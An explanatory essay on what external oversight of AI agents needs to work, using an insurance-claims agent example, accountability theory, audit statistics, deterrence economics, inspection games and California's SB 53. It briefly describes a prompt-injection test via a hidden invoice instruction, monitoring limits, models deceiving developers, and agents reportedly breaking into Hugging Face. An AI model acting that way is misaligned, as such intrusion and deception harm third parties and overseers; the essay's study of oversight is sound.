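# What External Oversight of AI Agents Needs in Order to Work

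## What counts as outside oversight of an AI agent

External oversight of AI agents is the work of people and bodies who examine, judge or sanction these agents, and the companies behind them, from outside those companies. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, an AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself with tools, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. Regulators, courts, auditors, security testers and complaint bodies all help oversee agents, but they differ greatly in what they can see and what they can make a company do.

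### The agent and the people around it

Researchers define AI agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required four properties: the system makes consequential decisions without constant user input, breaks a broad goal into steps, changes something in its environment, and handles new tasks that are loosely specified. In practice, the researchers looked for at least three tool calls without human help, and for write access to a computer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, in which the user chooses the goal and the agent chooses how to achieve it.

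Insurance claims are an everyday example. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) describes a CLARA Analytics product that the company calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. Suppose an insurer runs a similar agent. A warehouse worker hurts her back and files a claim. The agent reads it, requests her records from the hospital's system, compares the treatment with the policy, and pays or declines the claim. A claims handler reviews a sample of the files.

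Several parties build, use or are affected by this agent. The developer trained the underlying model, and a software vendor may have adapted it for claims work. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and its claims handlers are the users. The worker, her employer and the hospital are third parties. Reed and colleagues call someone in the worker's position the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had a part in producing it. They also point out that the developer knows how the model tends to fail and the insurer knows how it is used, but each knows little of what the other knows.

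### Inside and outside

Most day-to-day oversight of an agent happens inside the company. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it, and describes three layers. In the insurer's case, a claims handler overrides a single decision, engineers watch for drift across thousands of decisions and retrain the system, and a compliance officer enforces the law and the contracts. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) examines the same work from the perspective of an agent's users and concludes that they need to know enough about the system, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time.

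An insurer can give its staff all of these. It can also take them away, for instance by telling handlers to override less often because overrides slow the business down. An external overseer is a person or body outside both the developer and the deployer, and so does not answer to that manager. The price is usually distance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, describes the trade: a company's own statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may have no conflict of interest and often cannot see enough to assess the risk. (A firm that the company hires to examine it still counts as external here, although the fee may colour its judgement.)

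External overseers come in four main kinds. Regulators and courts examine whether conduct complies with the law. A regulator can withhold approval before a product reaches the market, or inspect and fine afterwards. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act allows national authorities to enter premises, inspect without notice, reverse-engineer samples, order a system off the market and impose fines. However, lawmakers have put off the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. A court usually acts later, after somebody has suffered a loss and sued. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so the injured worker would have to rely on other law.

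Auditors examine a company's records, systems and claims against stated criteria, and reach a conclusion that others can rely on. Their work includes verification, which is checking whether a particular statement is true, and evaluation, which is measuring how a system or organisation performs. An auditor might verify the insurer's statement that a person reviews every refusal, and evaluate how often the agent misreads a medical report. Audits traditionally happen at intervals, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for continuing assessment because the systems keep changing.

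Red teams attack a system to find failures before others do, mostly ahead of a release or a major change. A red team might hide an instruction to approve payment in a scanned invoice, a technique known as prompt injection, and check whether the agent's payment goes through. Many companies employ their own red teams, which count as internal oversight.

Appeal bodies, such as an ombudsman or a tribunal, examine one decision about one person, after the fact and at that person's request. The worker never chose to deal with an agent, so people designing such a system can easily forget her. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that researchers should test, from the standpoint of people who delegated nothing to an agent, whether its decisions can really be contested. The kinds of oversight overlap, since a court that hears her case is also acting as an appeal body.

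### Three conditions, and how each fails alone

Whether an overseer makes any difference depends on three conditions. The first is legibility, which means the overseer can see and understand enough of what the agent and the company do to judge it. The second is real consequences, which means a finding changes something that matters, such as a release, a permission, a practice or a decision about a person. The third is the power to impose a loss on the overseen party without its consent, through the overseer's own legal authority, money, staff or standing.

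An insurance regulator might be able to levy large fines but unable to obtain the agent's logs, the step-by-step records of what it did. If it imposed a fine based on refusal letters and a rising number of complaints, it would be close to guessing, because it could not tell whether the agent ignored the worker's scan, never received it, or applied a rule that somebody at the insurer wrote.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court had ample authority over sentencing but could not verify the tool's method, which the vendor held as a trade secret. It therefore allowed the tool with written warnings and forbade judges to treat the score as decisive. Disclosure would have solved most of that problem,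 since the tool was simple enough for any trained statistician to assess. Disclosure would help less with an AI agent. Reed and colleagues note that a language model asked to explain its reasoning will give a plausible account that may have no connection to the truth.

Suppose an auditor has everything the regulator lacked. She reads all the logs, finds that the agent declines claims whenever a hospital's reply arrives late, and reports this clearly. The insurer files her report and changes nothing. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, writes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them, although it can itself motivate some change in behaviour. *When Agents Act Unwatched* offers a useful distinction for such cases between a control that exists in a document, one that somebody has observed during action, and one that changes an outcome. It finds that current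 reporting often conflates the three. Even *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for audits, holds that they need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply.

The remaining failure, which is easier to miss, is that the overseer may be unable to enforce its rulings. Suppose the insurer sets up an appeal panel of independent doctors and lawyers, opens its files to them, and promises to honour their rulings. For a year it keeps the promise, and the worker gets her money. Then the panel finds that one of the agent's standing instructions is unfair. Following that ruling would mean reopening thousands of refused claims. The insurer declines, and the panel has no way to make it comply.

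During that first year, the panel's findings had real consequences, but the panel had no capacity to impose cost, because every payment depended on the insurer's agreement. A regulator can have that capacity without its findings having real consequences. It fines the insurer, the insurer pays out of a week's premiums, and the agent goes on declining the same claims. The first criterion is about what happens after a finding, whereas capacity to impose cost depends on who can make it happen when the company refuses. This difference matters once acting on a finding is expensive, but hardly matters while the two sides want the same thing. For example, a developer will often fix a security hole that an outside red team reports, since the developer wants it closed anyway.

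An authority also needs skilled staff to use its legal powers. If it cannot hire people who understand the logs, it will have trouble using its right to demand them. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in six units in late 2025, and paid between $52,000 and $109,000 a year for senior technical roles. METR, a private organisation that mainly evaluates the risks of agents, offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000.

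### What Bovens's account of accountability leaves open

Scholars of government worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Mark Bovens's article on European Union institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process has three stages: information, debate and judgement. Openness alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not guarantee that a forum will scrutinise it.

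Bovens sides with those who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition, since without it the actor is merely supplying information. But he prefers the word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective at securing redress even though they cannot formally sanction anyone.

Rost used these stages to rate existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost rated the governance of sentencing tools "strained" because trade secrecy blocks the information stage and there is no structured forum for debate. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI was rated "strong" because manufacturers submit evidence before sale, the agency keeps a database of adverse events, advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can issue recalls or withdraw authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, and the devices are mostly narrow systems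 that reviewers can still assess. None of the devices authorised by early 2025 used generative AI.

Legibility corresponds roughly to Bovens's information stage, and real consequences to the end of his judgement stage. Legibility requires somewhat more than information, since a company can hand over everything it holds without the forum understanding it. The larger addition is the capacity to impose penalties. In Bovens's account, the consequences need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit chamber exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. He also counts voluntary audits, where the actor has imposed the obligation on itself. This broad definition is sensible for mapping who answers to whom, but what an insurer will do with an unwelcome finding depends a good deal on who has the power to enforce it.

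An overseer without the power to punish can still be effective if someone else holds that power and uses it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a chain in which an auditor has the right to information and a court can punish anyone who withholds or falsifies it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) goes further and treats sanctions as what can compel an actor to take part in an accountability process at all. It also cites Lindberg's stricter view that accountability includes sanctions only for failing to answer properly, which would make obtaining legibility the main use of power.

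The three conditions have no counterpart to Bovens's debate stage. This omission matters because an insurer's right of reply can correct an auditor's mistake. However, the conditions apply equally to a red team or a regulator working before release, whereas Bovens's accountability concerns conduct that has already happened.

### Why agents are harder to oversee than fixed software

An insurer could get much of this wrong with an ordinary claims-scoring program. Agents put extra strain on each condition.

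Agents are less legible because test results from one setting are a weaker guide to how they will behave in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, had it run an office vending machine in 2025. After improvements to the model and its supervision, the agent did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The results differed because an agent's behavior depends on its tools, its permissions and the people it deals with. That is still true, though models have improved a great deal since then.

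Speed also makes oversight harder. An agent that decides 400 claims a day will have decided about 36,000 before a quarterly audit begins. Kolt doubts that human monitoring can be enough, since the point of using an agent is to do the work faster or better than people can. Kolt suggests that other AI systems could do the monitoring, though they share the weaknesses of the agents they watch.

The agent also works through systems that belong to other organisations. The claims agent uses the hospital's records and a bank's payment service, so the evidence of a single mistake may be in three places. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. A records clerk at the hospital may not know that an agent sent the request.

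Real consequences are harder to secure with an agent because it has already acted by the time anyone objects. With a scoring program, a person still makes the decision, at least in theory, and an objection can reach that person in time. When an agent refuses payment and the worker goes two months without treatment, a later finding can get her the money but cannot undo the delay. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk.

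The penalty has to fall on a company, because a fine aimed at the agent deters nothing. Agents do not by default value money or freedom, as Kolt observes. It is often unclear which company should be penalized, since the insurer can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the developer, and the developer can blame a faulty connection with the hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the makers of the tools agents use often fall outside the AI Act's main categories, so contracts largely determine their duties.

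An overseer with limited money and political support cannot strengthen everything at once. More logs do little for an auditor whose reports nobody acts on, and a regulator who cannot tell a careful insurer from a careless one gains little from larger fines. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of their 30 agents, which suggests that outsiders see too little, while the staffing of the AI Office suggests that they also have too little power to enforce. Supporters of different reforms disagree mainly about which condition is most lacking. Those who favor disclosure and voluntary review expect companies to act on most findings, while those who want a right of access for auditors and red teams expect companies to withhold the most damaging information. Advocates of stronger regulators and courts think findings without penalties are easy to ignore. Advocates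 of appeals argue that none of this helps the worker unless she can start the process herself.

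## How much a finding tells, and when a penalty deters

Some of these disagreements are about quantities, such as how far a clean audit should change anyone's opinion of an agent, and how large a penalty must be before a company changes what it does. Probability theory and economics offer short calculations for both. The examples below use invented companies, audits and sums of money, except where the figures come from a named work.

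### What a pass or a flag is worth

Suppose one in ten claims agents on the market is unsafe, and an auditor examines 1,000 of them. She flags 80% of the unsafe agents and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. So of the 100 unsafe agents she flags 80 and passes 20, and of the 900 safe agents she flags 90 and passes 810. A passed agent picked at random has a 20 in 830 chance of being unsafe, about 2.4%, down from 10% before the audit. For a flagged agent, the chance is 80 in 170, about 47%.

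Safe agents were nine times as common as unsafe ones to begin with, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Many people overlook this and would expect a figure nearer 80% after a flag. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and Dawes (1999) saw it in clinical psychology's debate over recovered memories of abuse.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times this ratio. A flag from this auditor has a ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, so it raises the odds that the system is unsafe from 1:9 to 8:9. A pass has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so it lowers the odds from 1:9 to 2:81.

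At a ratio of 1 the odds do not move. An auditor who passes 95% of safe agents and 95% of unsafe ones is in this position. Her reports may be long and careful, but a reader who starts at 10% should stay at 10% after a pass, and equally after a flag. (The high pass rate is not itself the trouble. An auditor who passed 95% of safe agents and only 5% of unsafe ones would be excellent.)

A test can also give strong evidence in one direction and almost none in the other. Suppose 10% of agents are unsafe, and a red team spends a week testing each agent. It finds a serious hole in 5% of the unsafe agents and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of the safe agents. If the team reports a hole, the probability that the agent is unsafe rises from 10% to about 85%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls only to 9.6%, because the team also finds nothing in 95% of unsafe agents.

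Readers rarely know an auditor's error rates. Someone could estimate them by planting faults in agents and counting how many the auditor finds. Without a test like this, readers have to guess how much to trust a pass.

### One pass out of three

A company can mislead people with truthful audits by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it commissions three audits of the same agent from equally good auditors whose mistakes are independent. If any of them passes the agent, the company publishes one pass and withholds the other results.

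A safe agent earns at least one pass in three audits 99.9% of the time. An unsafe agent fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so it earns at least one pass 48.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the published pass is therefore about 0.49 rather than 0.22, and the risk after it is 5.1%, more than twice the 2.4% a reader would infer if she thought there had been only one audit. With ten audits, the risk after a published pass would be 9%, almost as high as before any audit.

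Suppose the reader learns that there were three audits and that the other two flagged the agent. Three audits produce one pass and two flags for 38.4% of unsafe agents and 2.7% of safe ones, so the risk that this agent is unsafe is about 61%. The same report can mean a risk of 2.4%, 5.1% or 61%, depending on what the reader knows about the audits she hasn't seen. She could learn of those audits from a public register in which auditors enter each job before they begin it.

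Three published passes out of three would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.1%, but only if the auditors' errors are independent. Auditors who all run the same tests will tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, where they make identical errors, the second and third passes add no information and the risk stays at 2.4%.

### Three hundred clean trials

Much of the evidence about agents is that they completed some number of trials without a failure. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with such a run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p this rate is close to 3/n.

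After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero.

A failure rate of one per cent is high for a system that acts at scale. It would mean 10,000 failures in a million actions, or four wrong decisions a day for the insurer's agent, which decides 400 claims daily. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

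The rule also requires the trials to resemble actual use. Anthropic's vending agent did well in the company's own offices and badly at a newspaper, and no number of further trials in the offices would have revealed the difference. The trials must differ from one another too, since 300 rewordings of one invoice are closer to one trial than to 300. The rule does not apply to red teams, because their members pick the inputs they think most likely to cause a failure. A clean result from a red team may be stronger evidence than 3/n suggests if the attackers were skilled, or weaker if they were not.

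### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

When a company holds audit results and does not publish them, a classic economic argument implies that outsiders should assume the worst. The argument comes from Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, which describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Since vagueness earns him the lowest price consistent with his words, the seller does best to state the exact number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year, and economists call the result unravelling.

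Suppose audit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders at first assume that a company that doesn't publish its score has the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. That leaves only the lower half silent, so outsiders lower their guess to 25, and companies above 25 publish. This continues until outsiders assume that any silent company scored zero. If this happened in practice, a law against lying would be enough, without a law that compels disclosure.

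Grossman's result requires that the seller know the quality and that buyers know he knows it. Disclosure must cost almost nothing, buyers must draw the right inference from silence, and somebody must be able to check the statement afterwards.

Outsiders often don't know whether a company has any audit results to hide. Suppose 1,000 companies have one agent each, a tenth of the agents are unsafe, and half the companies commission a single audit from the auditor described earlier, for reasons unrelated to safety. Those that pass publish the result. The silent companies are then the 500 that were never audited and the 85 that failed. About 15% of these 585 companies have unsafe agents, compared with 47% of those that failed. Because outsiders can't tell which silent companies failed, a company that did looks much less risky than it knows it is. If outsiders knew that every company had commissioned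 an audit, silence would indicate a 47% risk. A rule that required companies to commission audits and disclose that they had done so could therefore reveal a good deal, even if companies still decided whether to publish the results.

A company with a good result may keep it private because the full report would expose customers' records or trade secrets, so a company with a bad result can give the same reason for withholding its own. Some customers never notice that a report is missing.

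The hardest condition to meet for AI agents is that somebody can check the claim. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "Our agent is safe" is much the same. He suggests that a warranty against breakdown can replace disclosure where quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to see. A developer that cannot prove its claims-handling agent is careful could promise to pay for every refusal that a tribunal overturns. If it offered only partial cover, buyers would have reason to suspect the worst about the agent.

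A statement that nobody can check, and that comes with no promise to pay if it is false, is what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty and a receiver who acts on it. In this model, messages can carry more information when the two want more similar things. At the extreme, a sender who always wants the same yes-or-no answer cannot convey any information (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). If saying "it is safe" were enough to win approval, companies with unsafe agents would say it too, and the regulator would learn to ignore it.

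When the conflict is milder, a company can still make vague statements that the regulator has reason to believe. Suppose true scores again run evenly from 0 to 100, and the company wants the regulator to believe a number 10 points above the truth. In the standard version of the model, the company can credibly convey only whether its score is above or below 30. A company at exactly 30 would like the regulator to think 40. If it says "low", the regulator assumes 15, the middle of the lower range, and if it says "high", the regulator assumes 65. Both are 25 points from 40, so the company has no reason to prefer either message. Companies with lower scores prefer "low", and those with higher scores prefer "high". If the company wants to look 25 or more points better than it is, it can't credibly convey anything about its score.

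Most real statements fall somewhere between claims that can be fully verified and cheap talk, which can't be checked and carries no penalty for lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) models this middle ground, where a lie might, for example, risk a random audit and a penalty. In the model, nearly every company exaggerates and the listener discounts what she hears, so she discounts an honest company's accurate statement too. She can still infer how companies with poor results are doing, but those near the top all make the same high claims, so she can't tell them apart. As the expected penalty for lying grows, companies exaggerate less and their statements approach the truth. An overseer that can check a few reports and punish false ones therefore learns more from all the reports, including those it never checks.

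### When a fine outweighs the gain

The modern economics of deterrence starts from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company complies with a rule if the probability of a penalty, multiplied by the size of the penalty, exceeds what it would gain from breaking the rule, and otherwise breaks it. Enforcement is costly too, so the aim, as the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises Becker's argument, is to minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it. Becker therefore did not think that society should try to prevent every offence.

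Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing an agent without the safety tests that the law requires. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the company will release the agent even if it is certain to be fined, so better detection cannot deter it. With a penalty of $600 million, the company breaks even when the probability of being penalized is one in six, and any higher probability deters it.

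That probability depends on proof and collection as well as detection. A regulator that notices half of all violations, proves half of the cases it notices, and collects the money in half of the cases it proves will penalise one violation in eight. The expected penalty is then $75 million, and the $600 million fine fails to deter. Losses outside the regulator's control also add to deterrence. If exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost customers, a $400 million fine deters as much as a $600 million fine would without that loss.

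An audit can detect a smaller share of deficiencies than the auditor's recognition rate suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. Her probability of catching a given deficient control is 0.32 in one annual audit and 0.686 over three. At 0.32, a penalty must exceed $312 million to deter an organisation that stands to gain $100 million. The book recommends better detection and better-targeted inspections rather than more auditors. By its own figures, however, perfect detection within the same eight controls would raise the probability only to 0.40, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 0.64. The recommendation depends on automated checks being cheap, which they may be, and on auditors being able to guess where the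 problems are.

A large penalty also deters less if the company cannot pay it in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. A start-up with $150 million in assets will therefore treat the $600 million penalty as $150 million, and the probability of being penalized needed to deter it rises from one in six to two in three. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), a mathematical model of regulation, counts only fines that the regulator can collect and treats unlimited fines as a theoretical benchmark.

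Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company has $15 million, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves the company only 5% of $15 million, or $750,000, so the company skips it. Under negligence, it removes the company's liability, which saves 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million, so the company takes it. This requires a court that can tell whether the company took proper care, which may be the difficult part when an AI agent is involved.

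The remedies have similar problems. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risks it creates, through its premiums, and encourages care if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured company may take less care than an uninsured one that stands to lose everything it owns. Shavell returned to this trade-off in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) and also warned that asset requirements can keep out small firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Other options in the 1986 article include making parent companies liable, criminal penalties for individuals, and safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Safety rules avoid the need to collect a huge sum afterwards, but how well they work depends on how well the regulator knows what to require.

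### When the inspector responds too

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that inspectors respond to the behavior of the people they inspect. When drivers slow down, for example, the police have less reason to patrol the road. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature, like rain, which is equally likely whether or not people carry umbrellas.

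The simplest version of his argument is a game between one company and one overseer, each of whom acts without knowing what the other will do. It needs four quantities:

- g is the company's gain from a violation.
- F is the fine it pays if the overseer inspects and finds the violation, with F larger than g.
- c is the cost of an inspection to the overseer.
- b is the overseer's benefit from catching a violation, with b larger than c.

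The payoffs below follow Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, but use different letters.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company violates | Company: g − F; overseer: b − c | Company: g; overseer: 0 |
| Company complies | Company: 0; overseer: −c | Company: 0; overseer: 0 |

No cell in this table is stable, because in each one either the company or the overseer would gain by switching. The overseer wants to inspect a company that violates, but a company that is inspected wants to comply. Once the company complies, the overseer would rather save the money it spends on inspections, and without inspections the company wants to violate again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing course.

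Let v be the probability of a violation. An inspection always costs c and brings in b with probability v, so on average it is worth vb − c. The overseer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when this equals zero, which gives v = c/b. Let i be the probability of an inspection. A violation always brings the company g and costs it F with probability i, so on average it is worth g − iF. The company is indifferent between violating and complying when i = g/F.

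Oddly, the violation rate in this solution doesn't depend on the company's payoffs. Suppose g is $100 million, the fine F is $600 million, the inspection cost c is $1 million and b is $10 million. The overseer inspects one time in six, and the company violates one time in ten. If lawmakers double the fine to $1.2 billion, the overseer inspects one time in twelve, and the company still violates one time in ten. Tsebelis expects violations to fall at first, then return as the overseer finds fewer of them and inspects less. If instead the cost of an inspection falls to $500,000, the violation rate halves to 5%.

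Tsebelis applied this to regulated industries as well as to speeding, and cited a 1978 review that found no clear evidence that larger penalties reduce crime. The review is weak support because noisy data could easily have produced the same finding even if penalties had a moderate effect, so the likelihood ratio is not far from 1.

His result also relies on b staying the same when F changes. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have really removed people's data from their models, the auditor's payoff includes the expected revenue from fines. If an overseer keeps the fines it collects, so that b equals F, the violation rate in the simple game becomes c/F, and a larger fine does reduce violations. (It also gives the overseer a reason to find violations that aren't there.)

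False alarms have the opposite effect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game to train one model that solves problems and another that audits its answers. The auditor bears an extra cost, f, whenever it audits good work, so the violation rate becomes (c + f)/(b + f). With the figures above, an f of $2 million, perhaps from lawsuits by companies that the overseer wrongly accused, raises the violation rate from 10% to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues also found, as Tsebelis did, that stronger penalties weaken the incentive to audit. They addressed this by adjusting both models' rewards during training, and reported up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks.

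Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that large fines work after all when the number of players is finite. In their simulations, companies and inspectors copy more successful peers until chance eliminates one of the behaviours. Violations are more likely to die out when the fine is either high or barely above the gain from a violation, and medium fines do worst. When inspectors are very rare compared with those they inspect, the size of the fine again stops mattering. These results support large fines less than they appear to, because in the model nobody can take up a behaviour that no one else is practising, whereas a real company can think of a violation by itself.

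The overseer should decide how often to inspect, announce the rate, and stick to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which extends Michael Maschler's work from the 1960s, shows that an inspector who can do this gets full compliance with essentially the same inspection rate that, without commitment, leaves the company violating some of the time. In the example, suppose the overseer draws companies by public lottery and inspects 17% of them, slightly more than one in six. A violation would now lose the company $2 million on average, so it complies. If each violation would do $300 million of harm, the overseer prevents $30 million of expected harm per company by spending $170,000 on inspections.

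Tsebelis had considered an overseer that moves first and thought his result would survive, because once everyone complied, the police would want to patrol less. He was right about that pressure. An overseer that inspects 17% of companies and never finds anything will look wasteful, and somebody will propose cutting its budget. But a committed overseer cannot give in, for example because a statute fixes the number of inspections and sets aside the money. India's data protection rules do something similar by requiring an independent audit every year for the organisations they class as significant. However, an agency that gets credit only for the violations it catches has no reason to want such a statute, since it would pay for the inspections and catch nobody.

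The money for inspections also has to last. In von Stengel's full model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the company can count them. The company complies while any remain and begins to violate when they run out.

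## The case for disclosure and voluntary outside review

Compulsory inspections need a law, a budget and inspectors who understand what they find. Many people in the AI industry and the Trump administration doubt that governments can provide all three in time. They would rather have companies publish their safety plans, report the results, and invite outsiders to check.

Much of their case rests on expertise, because the people who understand the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes President Trump telling reporters in September 2026 that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more specifically for reviewers the company trusts. The company wants to be publicly accountable,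 but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A trusted reviewer can read that information and publish conclusions, whereas a general duty to publish would probably have to exempt it.

Voluntary review can also happen sooner than a lawsuit. An invited reviewer can start within weeks, before any customer has used the model. A plaintiff usually can't sue until she has been injured, and may then wait years for documents.

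Supporters also argue that rules go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI, Duball reports. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, also points to the speed of progress but draws the opposite conclusion. In ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), he says that new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other and calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law". Johnson's point is strongest against laws that specify technical tests, because a law that gives somebody the right to inspect would go out of date more slowly.

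Finally, a bad report can hurt a company even without a fine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. If several companies invite reviewers, those that don't may start to look as if they are hiding something.

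Supporters differ about whether this is enough. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The chief executives of Meta and Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, called the current arrangements "a start".

### What California requires companies to disclose

California made part of this approach compulsory with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover companies that only deploy agents, such as an insurer that uses one to handle claims.

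A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The developer must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess these risks, and with each new model it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to involve any. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have made audits compulsory.

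Other information goes to the state in confidence. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter for overseeing agents because a company can use an agent for its own research long before anyone outside has access to it.

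The public sees little of what the companies file. The filings are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody may fall outside the definition. This question arose in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

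SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel for reports. These employee protections may be the most useful part of the law because an employee can contradict a published statement that outsiders have no other way to check.

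The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Basu reports that Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, more than two million times that amount. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, so the total could be larger if a court counted many breaches separately. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, a company can now be penalized for lying about such risks, but the penalty is small relative to the valuation Anthropic has in view.

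### How much the frameworks promise

SB 53 largely holds companies to their own frameworks, so its effect depends on what those frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

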